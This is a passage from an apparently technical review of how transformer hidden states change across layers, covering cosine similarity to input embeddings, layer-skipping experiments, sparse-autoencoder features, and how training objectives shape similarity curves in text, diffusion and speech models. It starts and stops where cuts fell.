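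The study is also limited because it measures only the last token of each text. Each text consists of a question and its answer options, so this token is always the end of the last option. Its embedding may have little to do with the question's subject, so a model may benefit from replacing it quickly. Lys and colleagues average over many positions in Wikitext sequences, which gives a more varied sample.

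Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied a related question in six models from the Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families. For 1,024 stretches of web text, each 256 tokens long, they compared the state at the last position with the final states of all the stretches. After just the first layer, a state was on average closer to its own final state than to those of the other stretches. This may be because both states still contain the current token, and the researchers tested that explanation in two ways.

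In one test, they compared a state only with the final states of texts that ended in the same token. The preference for its own final state shrank but did not disappear. The current token therefore explains some of the early similarity, and the rest of the text probably explains some too. In the other test, they removed each state's component along the current token's embedding. The preference after the first layer remained in all six models.

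The results of Mudarisov and colleagues show that the embedding's direction holds only part of what matters in an early state, although they did not measure how similar the states are to the embedding. As they point out, the current token may also be present in other directions, and a cosine with the embedding would not detect it there.

### Does the leftover input do any harm?

If leftover input interferes with prediction, a model with a weaker residual connection should predict better. Lys and colleagues tried this with GPT-2-style models of about 150 million parameters and 12 layers, which they trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They multiplied the old hidden state by a factor α before adding the layer's update:

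h(l+1) = α × h(l) + F(normalised h(l))

With α = 1 this is the ordinary design. With α = 0 none of the old state passes through directly, and training suffered, so they kept α above 0. *Cutting the Skip* traces this well-known difficulty to the mathematical conditioning of the layers during training and proposes a special initialisation to address it, so residual connections may not be strictly necessary.

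Lys and colleagues first weakened the connection at one layer at a time. Weakening it at the first layer consistently improved the loss on held-out text, and the last layer was the next best choice. In another version, the model learned during training where to weaken the connection. The weight was equal across all 12 layers at the start and ended up concentrated on the last one. The table gives the ordinary model's scores, which Lys and colleagues describe as accuracies, and how many points each modified version gained.

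| Test | Ordinary model | Gain with a fixed layer | Gain with a learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

All eight differences are positive, which is mildly encouraging. But Lys and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs, and two runs of the same model with different random starting weights can also differ by small amounts. The four tests use the same trained models, so they are not independent confirmations. Researchers would need several runs of each version to know whether gains this small are real.

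Even if the improvements are real, leftover input may not be the reason. In the equation above, F acts on a normalised copy, so multiplying h(l) by α doesn't change the update. An ordinary model could compute the same thing by scaling down its embeddings, position vectors and earlier updates by the factor α. (If the embeddings are tied, the final normalisation can make up for the smaller output scores.) A fixed α therefore doesn't let the model represent anything new. Any improvement must come from making a good solution easier to find in training, and a better balance of vector lengths could do that even if the input wasn't interfering with anything.

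The results for individual layers don't fit the leakage explanation very neatly either. If the problem were that input lingers too long, weakening the connection should help most in the later part of the network, around or after the shift. Weakening it at the last layer worked well, as expected, but weakening it at the first layer worked even better. Lys and colleagues say that the learned version also reduced the misalignment between input and output, but they give no figures, so it is hard to tell whether larger reductions go with larger gains.

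### Why do GPT-2 and the newer models differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A token counts as a top-five match once its cosine passes a fairly low threshold, about 0.13 with GPT-2's vocabulary, 768 dimensions and random embedding directions. Its cosine could fall from 1 to 0.2 while the match rate stayed at 100%, and then a modest further fall would make the match rate collapse. So the fact that input tokens stay in the top five for many layers in Gemma doesn't prove that their cosines stay high.

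This can't be the whole explanation, because the logit lens gave different results for the two models. In GPT-2 the current token was almost never the top prediction after the first layer, while in Gemma it often remained the top prediction for several layers. The two experiments used different texts and may have normalised the states differently, but these details seem unlikely to produce so large a gap.

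Tied embeddings don't explain the difference by themselves either. GPT-2 has them, and Gemma's input tokens decode to themselves through the unembedding, yet GPT-2's hidden states move away from the input embedding at once and Gemma's don't. Tying may still matter in combination with something else, since a tied model that keeps its input has to remove or outweigh it before the output to avoid predicting the current token again. None of these studies compared tied and untied versions of the same model, so this remains a guess.

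Song and Zhong's use of random tokens doesn't explain GPT-2's early jump, because nostalgebraist also saw it with ordinary English. Position vectors can't be the only cause either, because the logit lens showed the jump while comparing states with token embeddings alone. Position vectors may still have made Song and Zhong's cosines lower or higher than a comparison with the token's own embedding would have, which would be easy to check by computing both.

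That leaves the length of the embedding, which seems the most promising explanation and is also mostly untested. Layers in these models read a normalised copy of the hidden state, so the size of their updates doesn't automatically increase when the embedding is longer. A long embedding is simply harder to turn. GPT-2's first layer, if its updates were at right angles to the input, added a vector 10.87 times as long as the input, and the cosine fell to 0.09. Suppose now that the model multiplied its input by 22.6, as the original transformer did with embeddings of 512 numbers, and that the update stayed the same. The cosine after the first layer would be

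22.6 / √(22.6² + 10.87²) = 0.90

The first layer would do exactly the same computation and add the same vector in both cases, but one model would appear to discard its input immediately and the other to retain it.

In practice, a model that starts with longer embeddings might learn larger updates, which would remove much of this difference. The experiment that weakened the connection in the first layer comes closest to testing this, because it effectively shortened the input. But Lys and colleagues used it to look for better predictions, and they report no layer-by-layer similarities for those models. A direct test would be to train several copies of a small model, each with the input multiplied by a different constant, and measure both the cosine and the projection at every layer. If the cosine curves spread apart while the projections and the quality of the predictions stayed about the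 same, the contrast between GPT-2 and Gemma would be largely due to the scale of the input.

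## Can small changes at each layer add up to a completely different vector?

A hidden state can end up at a right angle to its input embedding even if each layer barely changes its direction. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between adjacent layers corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees, and five such turns in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees.

Where the vector ends up depends on how the turns combine. If the layers alternate between opposite directions, the similarity to the input never falls below 0.95. Another possibility is that every update is at right angles to the input and to all earlier updates. An update like this leaves the dot product with the embedding e unchanged and makes the hidden state 1/0.95 times as long, so each layer multiplies the similarity to the input by 0.95. After n layers,

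cos(h, e) = 0.95ⁿ

The cosine similarity between the hidden state and the input embedding is 0.77 after five layers and 0.21 after thirty. The hidden state's projection on the embedding stays at 1 throughout, because no layer has removed any of the embedding.

Adjacent-layer similarity is 0.95 in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart. Comparing states that are further apart can:

| Layers apart | Every turn the same way | Every update in a new direction | Turns back and forth |
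|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

### How much do real layers turn the vector?

*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the similarity between hidden states at adjacent layers in seven sizes of OPT, Meta's family of language models. In the largest, with 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, the similarity was around 0.99 from the second layer on. The first layer changed the hidden state's direction most, as in GPT-2.

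A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a turn of 8 degrees, so eleven layers that rotated the vector in the same direction would turn it by about a right angle. If the updates of all 95 layers after the first were at right angles to everything before them, the final state would have a cosine of 0.99⁹⁵ = 0.38 with the first layer's output. This estimate is very sensitive to rounding, since a cosine of 0.985 per layer would give 0.24 and 0.995 would give 0.62.

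Liu and colleagues also found that the updates are much shorter than the states they are added to, and that the cosine between update and state is close to 0, which means the updates point nearly at right angles to the state. They attribute both this cosine and the high similarity between adjacent layers to the difference in length. The difference in length can explain the similarity between adjacent layers, but not the cosine between update and state, which doesn't depend on their lengths.

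This still doesn't show which column of the table OPT resembles, because a vector that always turns the same way also moves nearly at right angles to itself at each step, just as someone walking along the equator always moves at right angles to the line from the Earth's centre. But Liu and colleagues compared states several layers apart and found that their similarity falls as the gap grows, so the turns don't simply cancel.

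Jiang and colleagues compared the hidden states of all pairs of layers in DeiT-S, a 12-layer image model, at the position used to make the prediction. Similarity rose steadily as layers got closer together, and hidden states from layers far apart were almost at right angles. Nearly all the average similarities were zero or positive.

The pattern depended on the training data. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the early layers changed the vector a lot and the later layers were similar to one another. In a model of the same design trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the vector changed throughout.

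Under Jiang and colleagues' shortest-path assumption, each vector moves in a straight line from its first state to its last. It would then turn in one direction within a single plane, so the angles between neighbouring layers would add up exactly to the angle between the first and last states. If the first and last of 12 states were at right angles, the eleven turns would average about 8 degrees, or a cosine of 0.99. A sum well above 90 degrees would mean the path bends, so adding up the angles would be a simple test of the assumption.

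The all-pairs evidence for text is limited. Jiang and colleagues made such a map for the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and saw a similar pattern. But they used one caption template with ten labels, so they tested only ten different texts.

### Do the features last from layer to layer?

Greff and colleagues used "refinement" to mean that successive layers keep the same features. Similar vectors don't guarantee this. Suppose a hidden state contains one feature of strength 10 and 31 features of strength 0.41, all at right angles to each other. A layer could replace all 31 weak features with new ones of the same strength, at right angles to each other and to all the old features, and the cosine between the old state and the new one would still be 0.95.

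Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, looked at features more directly in the Pythia models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them, here up to 32. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, but Lawson and colleagues trained a single dictionary on the states from all layers, which let them follow a feature through the network.

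Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for a single prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", most were active at only one. The layer at which a feature appears seems to vary with the token. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual connection carries it forward.

Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance of the layer numbers at which features are active. Across many tokens, an individual feature's variance averaged 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together. For a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1 to 10% of its variance across tokens.

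The second range still allows a feature to be active at several layers. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, the total variance would be about 48. A feature with 70% of this would have a variance of 34, and 1 to 10% of that is 0.34 to 3.4. A feature equally active at three to six consecutive layers would have a variance in this range. The real average probably combines many features that appear at one layer with some that last much longer.

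A feature might also seem to disappear because its direction drifts. The dictionary's directions are fixed, so it could record one drifting feature as several different ones. Lawson and colleagues checked this with Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens, which uses a learned map for each layer to convert its states into the coordinates of the last layer. A feature's activity for a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The tuned lens is trained to match predictions rather than features, so it may not correct all the drift. Still, the result is evidence against most features persisting through long stretches of the network.

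### Why the two halves of Llama behave differently

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, calculated the cosine between each layer's update and the hidden state it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their main results come from ten problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. They take a cosine near 0 to mean that the update adds a new feature, a negative cosine to mean that it erases features, and a positive cosine to mean that it strengthens them.

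The first layer's value was close to 0, and they think this is because the layer mostly brings in context from neighbouring tokens. The values were then mostly positive, in a phase they describe as refining features, and largely negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle, the values switched sharply to positive. At the same depth, the updates became much shorter relative to the state, especially those from attention, and grew again only in the last few layers.

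The length of an update relative to the state should decline somewhat with depth. If each layer adds an equally long vector in a new direction, the length of the state grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, so the relative length of an update falls gradually from 0.32 at the tenth layer to 0.16 at the fortieth. This doesn't explain a sudden drop halfway through the network. Training probably caused that drop, and a comparison with an untrained network could confirm this.

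The labels "erasing" and "strengthening" are less reliable. Csordás and colleagues point out that models may store more features than they have dimensions, so that features overlap, and that the cosine misses new features when a layer adds them while erasing or strengthening old ones. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the cosine. If a state has strengths (3, 1) on two features and the update is (−1, 3), the layer weakens the first feature and strengthens the second, but the cosine is 0, so the update would be counted as adding something new.

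A positive cosine is also not good evidence of refinement. Llama's layers and unembedding all read normalised copies of the state, so an update in exactly the same direction as the state doesn't change what they read. It only makes the state longer, and therefore harder for later layers to turn. Any useful work in the second half must come from the part of the update at right angles to the state, which the sign of the cosine doesn't measure. A negative cosine doesn't show that a layer is removing the input embedding, because by then the state consists largely of earlier updates and the layer may be cancelling those.

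The layer-skipping tests are more convincing. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with one layer left out, and measured how much each later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. They recorded the largest change at any position in any prompt, so the low values for late layers don't come from averaging away a few strong effects.

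However, the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output. They seem to make adjustments that the prediction needs but that other layers mostly don't build on. In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half then made almost no difference, apart from a few layers near the top. So the late layers work mainly on predicting the next token and compute little that the model reuses at later positions.

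Predictions read from the hidden states with the logit lens start approaching the final prediction at about the depth where the other measures change. Together these results support refinement of the prediction only in the second half of the network, because the early layers depend heavily on one another and make larger changes. Even for the late layers, a direct test of the falling-loss claim would have to compare each update with the direction that lowers the loss.

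### Can a model do without layers that change little?

High adjacent-layer similarity has also led researchers to call layers redundant. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divide Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B into stages that interpret the question, reason about it, and produce text. They call layers late in the reasoning stage "idle" if their adjacent-layer similarity exceeds 0.95, because they think such layers add little information. They took this measure from earlier work on removing layers, by Gromov and colleagues and by Men and colleagues, and use it to help choose which layers to fine-tune.

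A cutoff of 0.95 is too low to establish this. Suppose again that every layer adds an equally long vector in a completely new direction. The adjacent-layer similarity at layer n is then

√(n / (n + 1))

which is 0.953 at the tenth layer and 0.988 at the fortieth. Every layer from the tenth on would count as idle, although each adds as much as the first. In one of the cases that Shao and colleagues plot, layers 23 to 28 pass the cutoff. Six turns of up to 18 degrees could add up to 109 degrees. To judge whether a model could lose the whole block, it would make more sense to compare the state before layer 23 with the state after layer 28.

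OPT-175B shows how costly the inference can be. With a typical similarity of 0.99, nearly all its layers would pass. Liu and colleagues tried skipping some of them without any further training. The table gives the model's accuracy on six tests, with the score from guessing for comparison. (The last column assumes that their label "Skip 2/4" means half of the layers.)

| Test | Guessing | Full model | Quarter skipped | Half skipped |
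|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.50 | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.690 |
| PIQA | 0.50 | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.688 |
| Winogrande | 0.50 | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.538 |
| HellaSwag | 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.441 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.25 | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0.340 |
| LAMBADA | about 0 | 0.758 | 0.639 | 0.024 |

Losing a quarter of the layers did moderate damage, but losing half left the model close to guessing on Winogrande and nearly unable to do LAMBADA. LAMBADA requires the exact last word of a passage, while the other tests only require choosing between a few answers. Small errors in the scores over the whole vocabulary can easily change the top word without changing which of two answers scores higher. BLOOM, another large language model, still scored 0.302 on LAMBADA under the same setting, so the damage also depends on the model.

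Csordás and colleagues cite a similar contrast from Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's layers didn't significantly affect its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but did hurt its performance on maths. Whether a layer is redundant therefore depends on the task.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept every layer of OPT-175B but grouped the layers in pairs. Both layers in a pair read the state from before the pair, and the model added both updates to it. For most pairs, the second layer's input would have had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with its usual input, yet accuracy fell to 0 on LAMBADA and to chance on HellaSwag. If the grouping included the first two layers, that pair alone could have caused much of the damage, because the first layer changes the vector so much. Repeating the experiment with the first layer unpaired would show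 how much the small differences in input matter.

A small update can change which token the model predicts. Suppose the final normalised state has 4,096 numbers and a length of 64, and two tokens have unembedding rows of length 1 at right angles. If the state has a cosine of 0.10 with token A and 0.06 with token B, their scores are 6.4 and 3.84, and the softmax makes A about 13 times as likely as B. To swap the two cosines, a layer needs an update only 6% as long as the state. The states before and after the update would have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but B would now be about 13 times as likely as A.

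A layer may also do important work for only a few tokens. If it leaves 99 out of 100 tokens unchanged and rotates the other by 90 degrees, its mean adjacent-layer similarity is 0.99. The median, which Liu and colleagues report, would be 1.

Even when later states look alike, the last layers may still be improving the answer. Jiang and colleagues found the later layers of their CIFAR-10 model so similar that they suggested removing some. But when they applied the final classifier to each layer's output, its accuracy on the training images kept rising up to the last layer.

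### One computation over more layers

Adjacent-layer similarity also depends on how many layers a model has. Csordás and colleagues compared two separately trained Qwen 2.5 language models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller model's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the deeper model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the shallower one than one that does entirely new computations. But the maps weren't perfect, and the part of the hidden states they failed to predict could come from new computations.

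They also found no sign that harder problems make a model rely more on its later layers, using maths questions of different difficulty and factual questions that need several steps. But small transformers that they trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps of a calculation, so the lack of such an effect isn't a fixed property of transformers.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a case in which the steps of the computation are known. They trained small transformers on artificial languages whose sentences come from four levels of grammatical rules. The best way to predict the next token is to work out the higher-level symbols from the tokens seen so far, then work back down to the next token, which takes seven steps. Most of their models had eight layers, but they report that any number from seven up leads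 to the same conclusions, and that extra layers "simply stretch the layerwise profile across network depth".

The profile shows how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation at each layer, so the result doesn't directly measure how far each layer turns the vector. But it suggests a reason to be cautious about treating small changes between layers as refinement. Working out a new level of symbols is a distinct step, not an improvement of the previous level. If a 28-layer model spreads seven such steps evenly, each layer does a quarter of a step, which may look like gradual refinement.

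The number of layers that share a computation could have a large effect on the cosine similarity between adjacent layers. If a computation turns the vector by 90 degrees in one plane, seven equal steps give a similarity of 0.975 and 28 give 0.998, even though the total change is the same.

This may partly explain why Lawson and colleagues found higher similarities between adjacent layers in larger Pythia models, even after subtracting the average vector at each layer. The smallest model has 6 layers and the largest they used has 24. But depth can't be the full explanation if similarity rises with every increase in size, because the model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers and the one with 1 billion has 16.

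## Does the pattern depend on what the model is trained to predict?

GPT-2 and Gemma both predict the next token, so we can't tell from them alone whether hidden states become less similar to the input embeddings because of the transformer's design or because of the task. A model trained to fill in masked words is a useful comparison because, when nothing in a sentence is masked, the correct prediction at each position is the token already there. If the task drives the change in similarity, this model's last hidden states should resemble its input embeddings again.

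### One architecture, three tasks

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers with the same design and starting weights on the same English text. One predicted the next token and one predicted masked tokens. The third was the encoder of a translation system, which reads the source sentence and passes its hidden states to a second network that generates the translation.

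They measured how much a hidden state reveals about the token at its position. For each model they collected the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, then sorted each layer's states into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. The mutual information between cluster c and token t is

MI = Σ p(c, t) × ln( p(c, t) / (p(c) × p(t)) )

This is 0 if the cluster gives no information about the token. With two equally common tokens, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if each cluster contains only one of the two.

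Information about the input token fell with depth in the next-token model and fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked-token model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, two phases that Voita and colleagues called "context encoding" and "token reconstruction". A test of whether a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word gave similar curves, even though the other candidates were easily confused words (such as "are" and "was" for "is"). The findings also held with different starting weights, different amounts of data and a second language pair.

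The recovery could be a return to the input or a move towards the correct answer, because in an unmasked sentence the two are the same token. Voita and colleagues separated these explanations by using the fact that masked-token training replaces some tokens with random ones and trains the model to predict the originals. At those positions, information about the token in the input fell while information about the original token rose. So the last layers move towards the correct answer, and they return to the input only when it matches that answer.

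The fall in the early layers is harder to interpret. Clusters reflect the largest differences between vectors, so large updates from the context could spread one word across many clusters even if its embedding remained in the sum. Voita and colleagues suggest that the recovered information comes from other tokens in the context. But at an unmasked position, the residual connection could also have preserved information about the token through every layer, and the last layers could simply have made it more prominent.

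### How canonical correlation analysis differs from a cosine

The evidence from speech models relies on a different measure. These models cut a recording into short frames, and a few initial layers, usually convolutional, turn each frame into a vector. Speech researchers call these vectors "local features". They serve as the transformer's input embeddings, although they don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

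Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the local features x with the hidden states y over many frames. It looks for two lists of weights, a and b, that make the weighted sums a · x and b · y correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, the score is

CCA similarity = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …

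where the α's add up to 1. In the version that these studies use, directions that account for more of the data get larger α's. The maximum score is 1.

Like CKA, CCA ignores a rotation that a layer applies to all its vectors, so it can be 1 when every cosine is 0. It can also be close to 0 when every cosine is close to 1. Suppose all local features and hidden states share one component of length 10, and each also has an unrelated part of length 1 at right angles to everything else. Their cosines are 100/101 = 0.99, but CCA would be close to 0 because it subtracts the average first. If CCA falls, the layers must therefore have removed part of the input, changed it in a non-linear way, or mixed it with something that varies from frame to frame, because a common rotation or a shared component can't lower CCA.

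Voita and colleagues also used CCA to compare adjacent layers. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the states less than the one before, but the other two models showed no steady decline. In the next-token and translation models, common tokens changed more than rare ones, which fits nostalgebraist's guess that GPT-2 preserves rare tokens.

### Speech models return to the input if they have to recover it

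In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) compared fifteen speech models using about 180,000 frames from 500 audiobook recordings. She fitted the weights on one part of the data and calculated the score on another, so chance correlations would not inflate the score.

| Models | What they learn to recover | Similarity to the input with depth |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, XLSR-53, FaST-VGS+ | Their own local features | Falls, then clearly rises |
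| HuBERT, WavLM | Clusters of states from a middle layer | Falls, then rises less |
| data2vec | An average over the top layers | Falls, rises, then drops in the deepest layers |
| Whisper | Text | Keeps falling |
| AV-HuBERT, FaST-VGS, VG-HuBERT | Targets that involve images or video | Keeps falling |

Models with the same kind of objective had similar curves whatever their size or training data. In an untrained network the representations changed little across layers, so the architecture alone does not produce these shapes. (That applies to CCA. An untrained layer could still turn every vector a long way without lowering the score much.)

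Two models don't fit neatly into these groups. AV-HuBERT predicts clusters of its own earlier states, as HuBERT does, but learns to do this from lip-reading videos. FaST-VGS learns only to match speech with images, yet Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, described it as returning towards its input and could not explain why. FaST-VGS may do this because it starts from eight trained layers of wav2vec 2.0.

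An earlier experiment gives better evidence that the task is responsible. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) reports the return to the input in wav2vec 2.0, which is trained to distinguish the true features of a masked stretch of sound from wrong ones. In copies trained further to transcribe speech, the return disappeared and the deeper layers kept moving away from the input. For the smaller model, both kinds of training used the same 960 hours of recordings, so neither the architecture nor the audio can explain the change.

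Pasad and colleagues concluded that the last layers are too specialised for the original task to be a good starting point for transcription. In their test, resetting the top three layers to random weights before training on ten minutes of transcribed speech reduced the share of words the model got wrong from 49.0% to 44.1%. The survey *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) mentions a related result for SimCLR, an image model whose middle layers contain more information about an image's class than its final layers.

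### Is it the target or the form of the loss?

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in their targets and also in their losses. wav2vec 2.0 has a contrastive loss with only a sample of wrong answers, while HuBERT chooses from all possible labels. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, trained HuBERT with each loss in turn. They did this for two rounds of training. The labels in the first round were clusters of simple acoustic measurements, and the labels in the second were clusters of hidden states from a first-round model. (The "iterative refinement" in their title means this improvement of the labels, and has nothing to do with layers refining a hidden state.)

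The pattern depended heavily on the labels and little on the loss. In first-round models, the CCA similarity between hidden states and word identity peaked at about 0.6 and fell almost to its initial level by the last layer. In second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 and fell much less. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as long as both rounds combined still showed the same pattern as the first-round models.

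Huo and Dunbar measured similarity to words, phonemes and speakers, not to the input, so their results support the explanation of Pasad's curves only indirectly. The results still suggest that what a model is trained to predict matters more than the loss function.

### Masked diffusion models

Zhong and colleagues studied LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 32 layers that fills in masked text over several passes. They mostly used ten maths problems. Similarity between adjacent layers averaged 0.930, but the change from the embedding to the first layer was exceptionally large. Similarity fell gradually as the distance between layers increased, by both cosine and CKA.

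Zhong and colleagues call this smooth, but a cosine similarity of 0.930 means that the hidden state turns by about 22 degrees, compared with 8 degrees in OPT-175B. An update at right angles to the state would have to be 40% as long as the state itself to turn it that far.

Every masked position starts from the same mask embedding, which contains nothing about the missing word and is never the right answer, while a visible position starts from the embedding of a token that will stay in the text. An average over all positions combines these two cases, and it can change from one pass to the next just because fewer masks remain. To test whether the training task causes hidden states to move back toward the input embeddings, researchers would need separate curves for masked and visible positions.

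Zhong and colleagues do separate masked from visible positions when they use the logit lens. At both, the predictions read from the hidden states matched the final text better with depth, and the match was higher at visible positions. The improvement at masked positions is good evidence that the layers build up a prediction, because there was no input word to preserve. But the final text is the model's own output, so the test doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct.

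Two other measures used by Zhong and colleagues add less evidence than they seem to. One is the cosine between each update and the remaining path to the final state. They take positive values as a sign of movement towards the final representation. But like similarity to the final state, this cosine rises even when the updates share no common direction, because the remaining path includes the update itself. If k updates remain, equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine is 1/√k, which is 0.18 with 32 layers to go, 0.5 with four to go, and 1 at the last layer.

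The other measure counts the wrong predictions that each layer corrects and the right ones it spoils. In the later layers, corrections outnumber spoiled predictions. This follows from the rising accuracy, since the difference between the two rates is exactly the change in accuracy from one layer to the next. The separate rates are more informative because they show how many right predictions a layer spoils even when accuracy rises overall.

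Removing layers gave a more mixed picture. The full model solved seven of the ten problems:

| Layers removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One (average over positions) | 60.9% |
| Two in a row (average) | 48.8% |
| Four in a row (average) | 28.8% |
| Layers 1–4 | 0% |
| Layers 15–18 | 30% |
| Layers 29–32 | 10% |

Each problem is worth ten points, so the differences between the last three rows are imprecise. The complete failure without layers 1 to 4 fits the idea that early layers create a representation and later ones refine it, but the middle layers are needed too. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that LLaDA kept 88% of its accuracy with four layers skipped, while the average score here is about 41% of the original. The result must depend heavily on the test and on which layers are skipped.

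Zhong and colleagues also fed the final hidden states of one pass into the next. With further training, this raised the base model's accuracy on the full set of maths problems from 64.75% to 79.23%. Training on the same data without the extra connection gave 71.34%. After training, the instruction-tuned model scored 83.47% with the connection and 83.24% without it, so almost all of its improvement came from the training. The base model's result suggests that the final hidden states contain something useful to the next pass, but it doesn't show how the layers produced it.

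### What the objective doesn't explain

The evidence that the training objective shapes the end of the curve is fairly strong. The random-replacement test and the fine-tuned speech models both support this, and the late shift from the current token to the next one in Gemma, Llama and Mistral is consistent with it. The objective explains the beginning of the curve less well, since GPT-2 and Gemma differ there despite being trained on the same task.

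The training objective can also affect the pattern when the last state doesn't have to match a target. Whisper's encoder and the translation encoder both pass their states to a second network that writes text. Whisper's states keep moving away from the input, while the translation encoder retains most of the information about each token. This may be because translation depends on the identity of each word, whereas transcription doesn't require much of the detail in how a word sounded. The two studies used different measures, though, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

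Even Voita and colleagues' comparison varied more than the training objective. Their next-token model could attend only to earlier tokens, while the other two could attend to the whole sentence. The masked-token model also trained for a fixed one million steps, while the others trained until they stopped improving.

The speech models differ much more. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio in many languages, and the smaller wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours of English. Data can matter by itself, as it did for Jiang and colleagues' image models. Whisper and AV-HuBERT also compute their local features from spectrograms instead of raw sound, which changes the reference vectors. Model size is less of a concern, because the curves looked alike in smaller and larger versions.

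A model's layers may also have been shaped by the objective used to train its starting weights, rather than by its current one. Dream-7B is a diffusion model that began as a next-token model. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* reports that its hidden states kept the pattern of next-token models after diffusion training, and that its response to skipped layers was closer to that of the next-token model Qwen2.5 than to that of LLaDA.

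A cleaner test would be to train three copies of a small transformer with causal attention on the same text, one to predict the next token, one to repeat the current token, and one to output the previous token. If the training objective determines how similar the final hidden states are to the input embeddings, only the copy trained to repeat the current token should end with high similarity.

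## What else can raise or lower the similarity?

Researchers have to rule out simpler causes, such as the architecture itself or a few unusually large numbers in the vectors, before they attribute a similarity curve to what a model has learned.

### An untrained network already has a curve

A network with residual connections produces a similarity curve before any training, because random weights also produce updates, and these add up. A 12-layer transformer makes 24 updates, one for each attention part and one for each feed-forward part. Suppose that every update is c times as long as the input embedding and at right angles to the embedding and to all the other updates. After the last layer,

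cos(h, e) = 1 / √(1 + 24c²)

The similarity is 0.90 for c = 0.1 and 0.20 for c = 1. Right angles are a fair assumption for random weights in hundreds of dimensions, and c depends on the size of the starting weights and embeddings. A trained model with a final similarity of 0.20 may therefore have had the same value before training.

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, compared trained and untrained copies of three models: the smallest GPT-2, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. In the trained models, the similarity between adjacent layers went through three phases. In GPT-2, it was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half, and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. In the untrained copies, it stayed above 0.92 at every layer.

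If these figures are right, similarity between neighbouring layers is high before training, and training lowers it. So a value of 0.95 in a trained model isn't evidence that the model has learned to refine anything.

The untrained figure is less informative about similarity to the input, which Pandey and colleagues did not report. In the example above, adjacent-layer similarity is lowest at the first layer, where it equals 1/√(1 + 2c²), so it stays above 0.92 at every layer when c is below 0.30. For those values of c, the final similarity to the input could be anywhere between 0.56 and 1.

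The experiment was also small, with 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens and one random set of starting weights per model. It averaged the vectors over tokens before taking cosines. The caption of a figure on ambiguous words attributes a ratio of 6.5 to "mock data", while the text gives 5.6 for GPT-2. Although that figure isn't about adjacent-layer similarity, it is a reason to treat the paper's numbers as provisional until someone repeats the measurements.

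Pandey and colleagues also put the layers in random order, which removed several of the effects they had found. The architecture could still be the cause of those effects. Even in an untrained network, neighbouring states share more of their updates than distant ones do, so shuffling would lower the adjacent-layer similarity there too.

An untrained copy isn't a perfect baseline, because training also changes the length of the updates. A second baseline keeps the trained model's lengths but gives the updates random directions:

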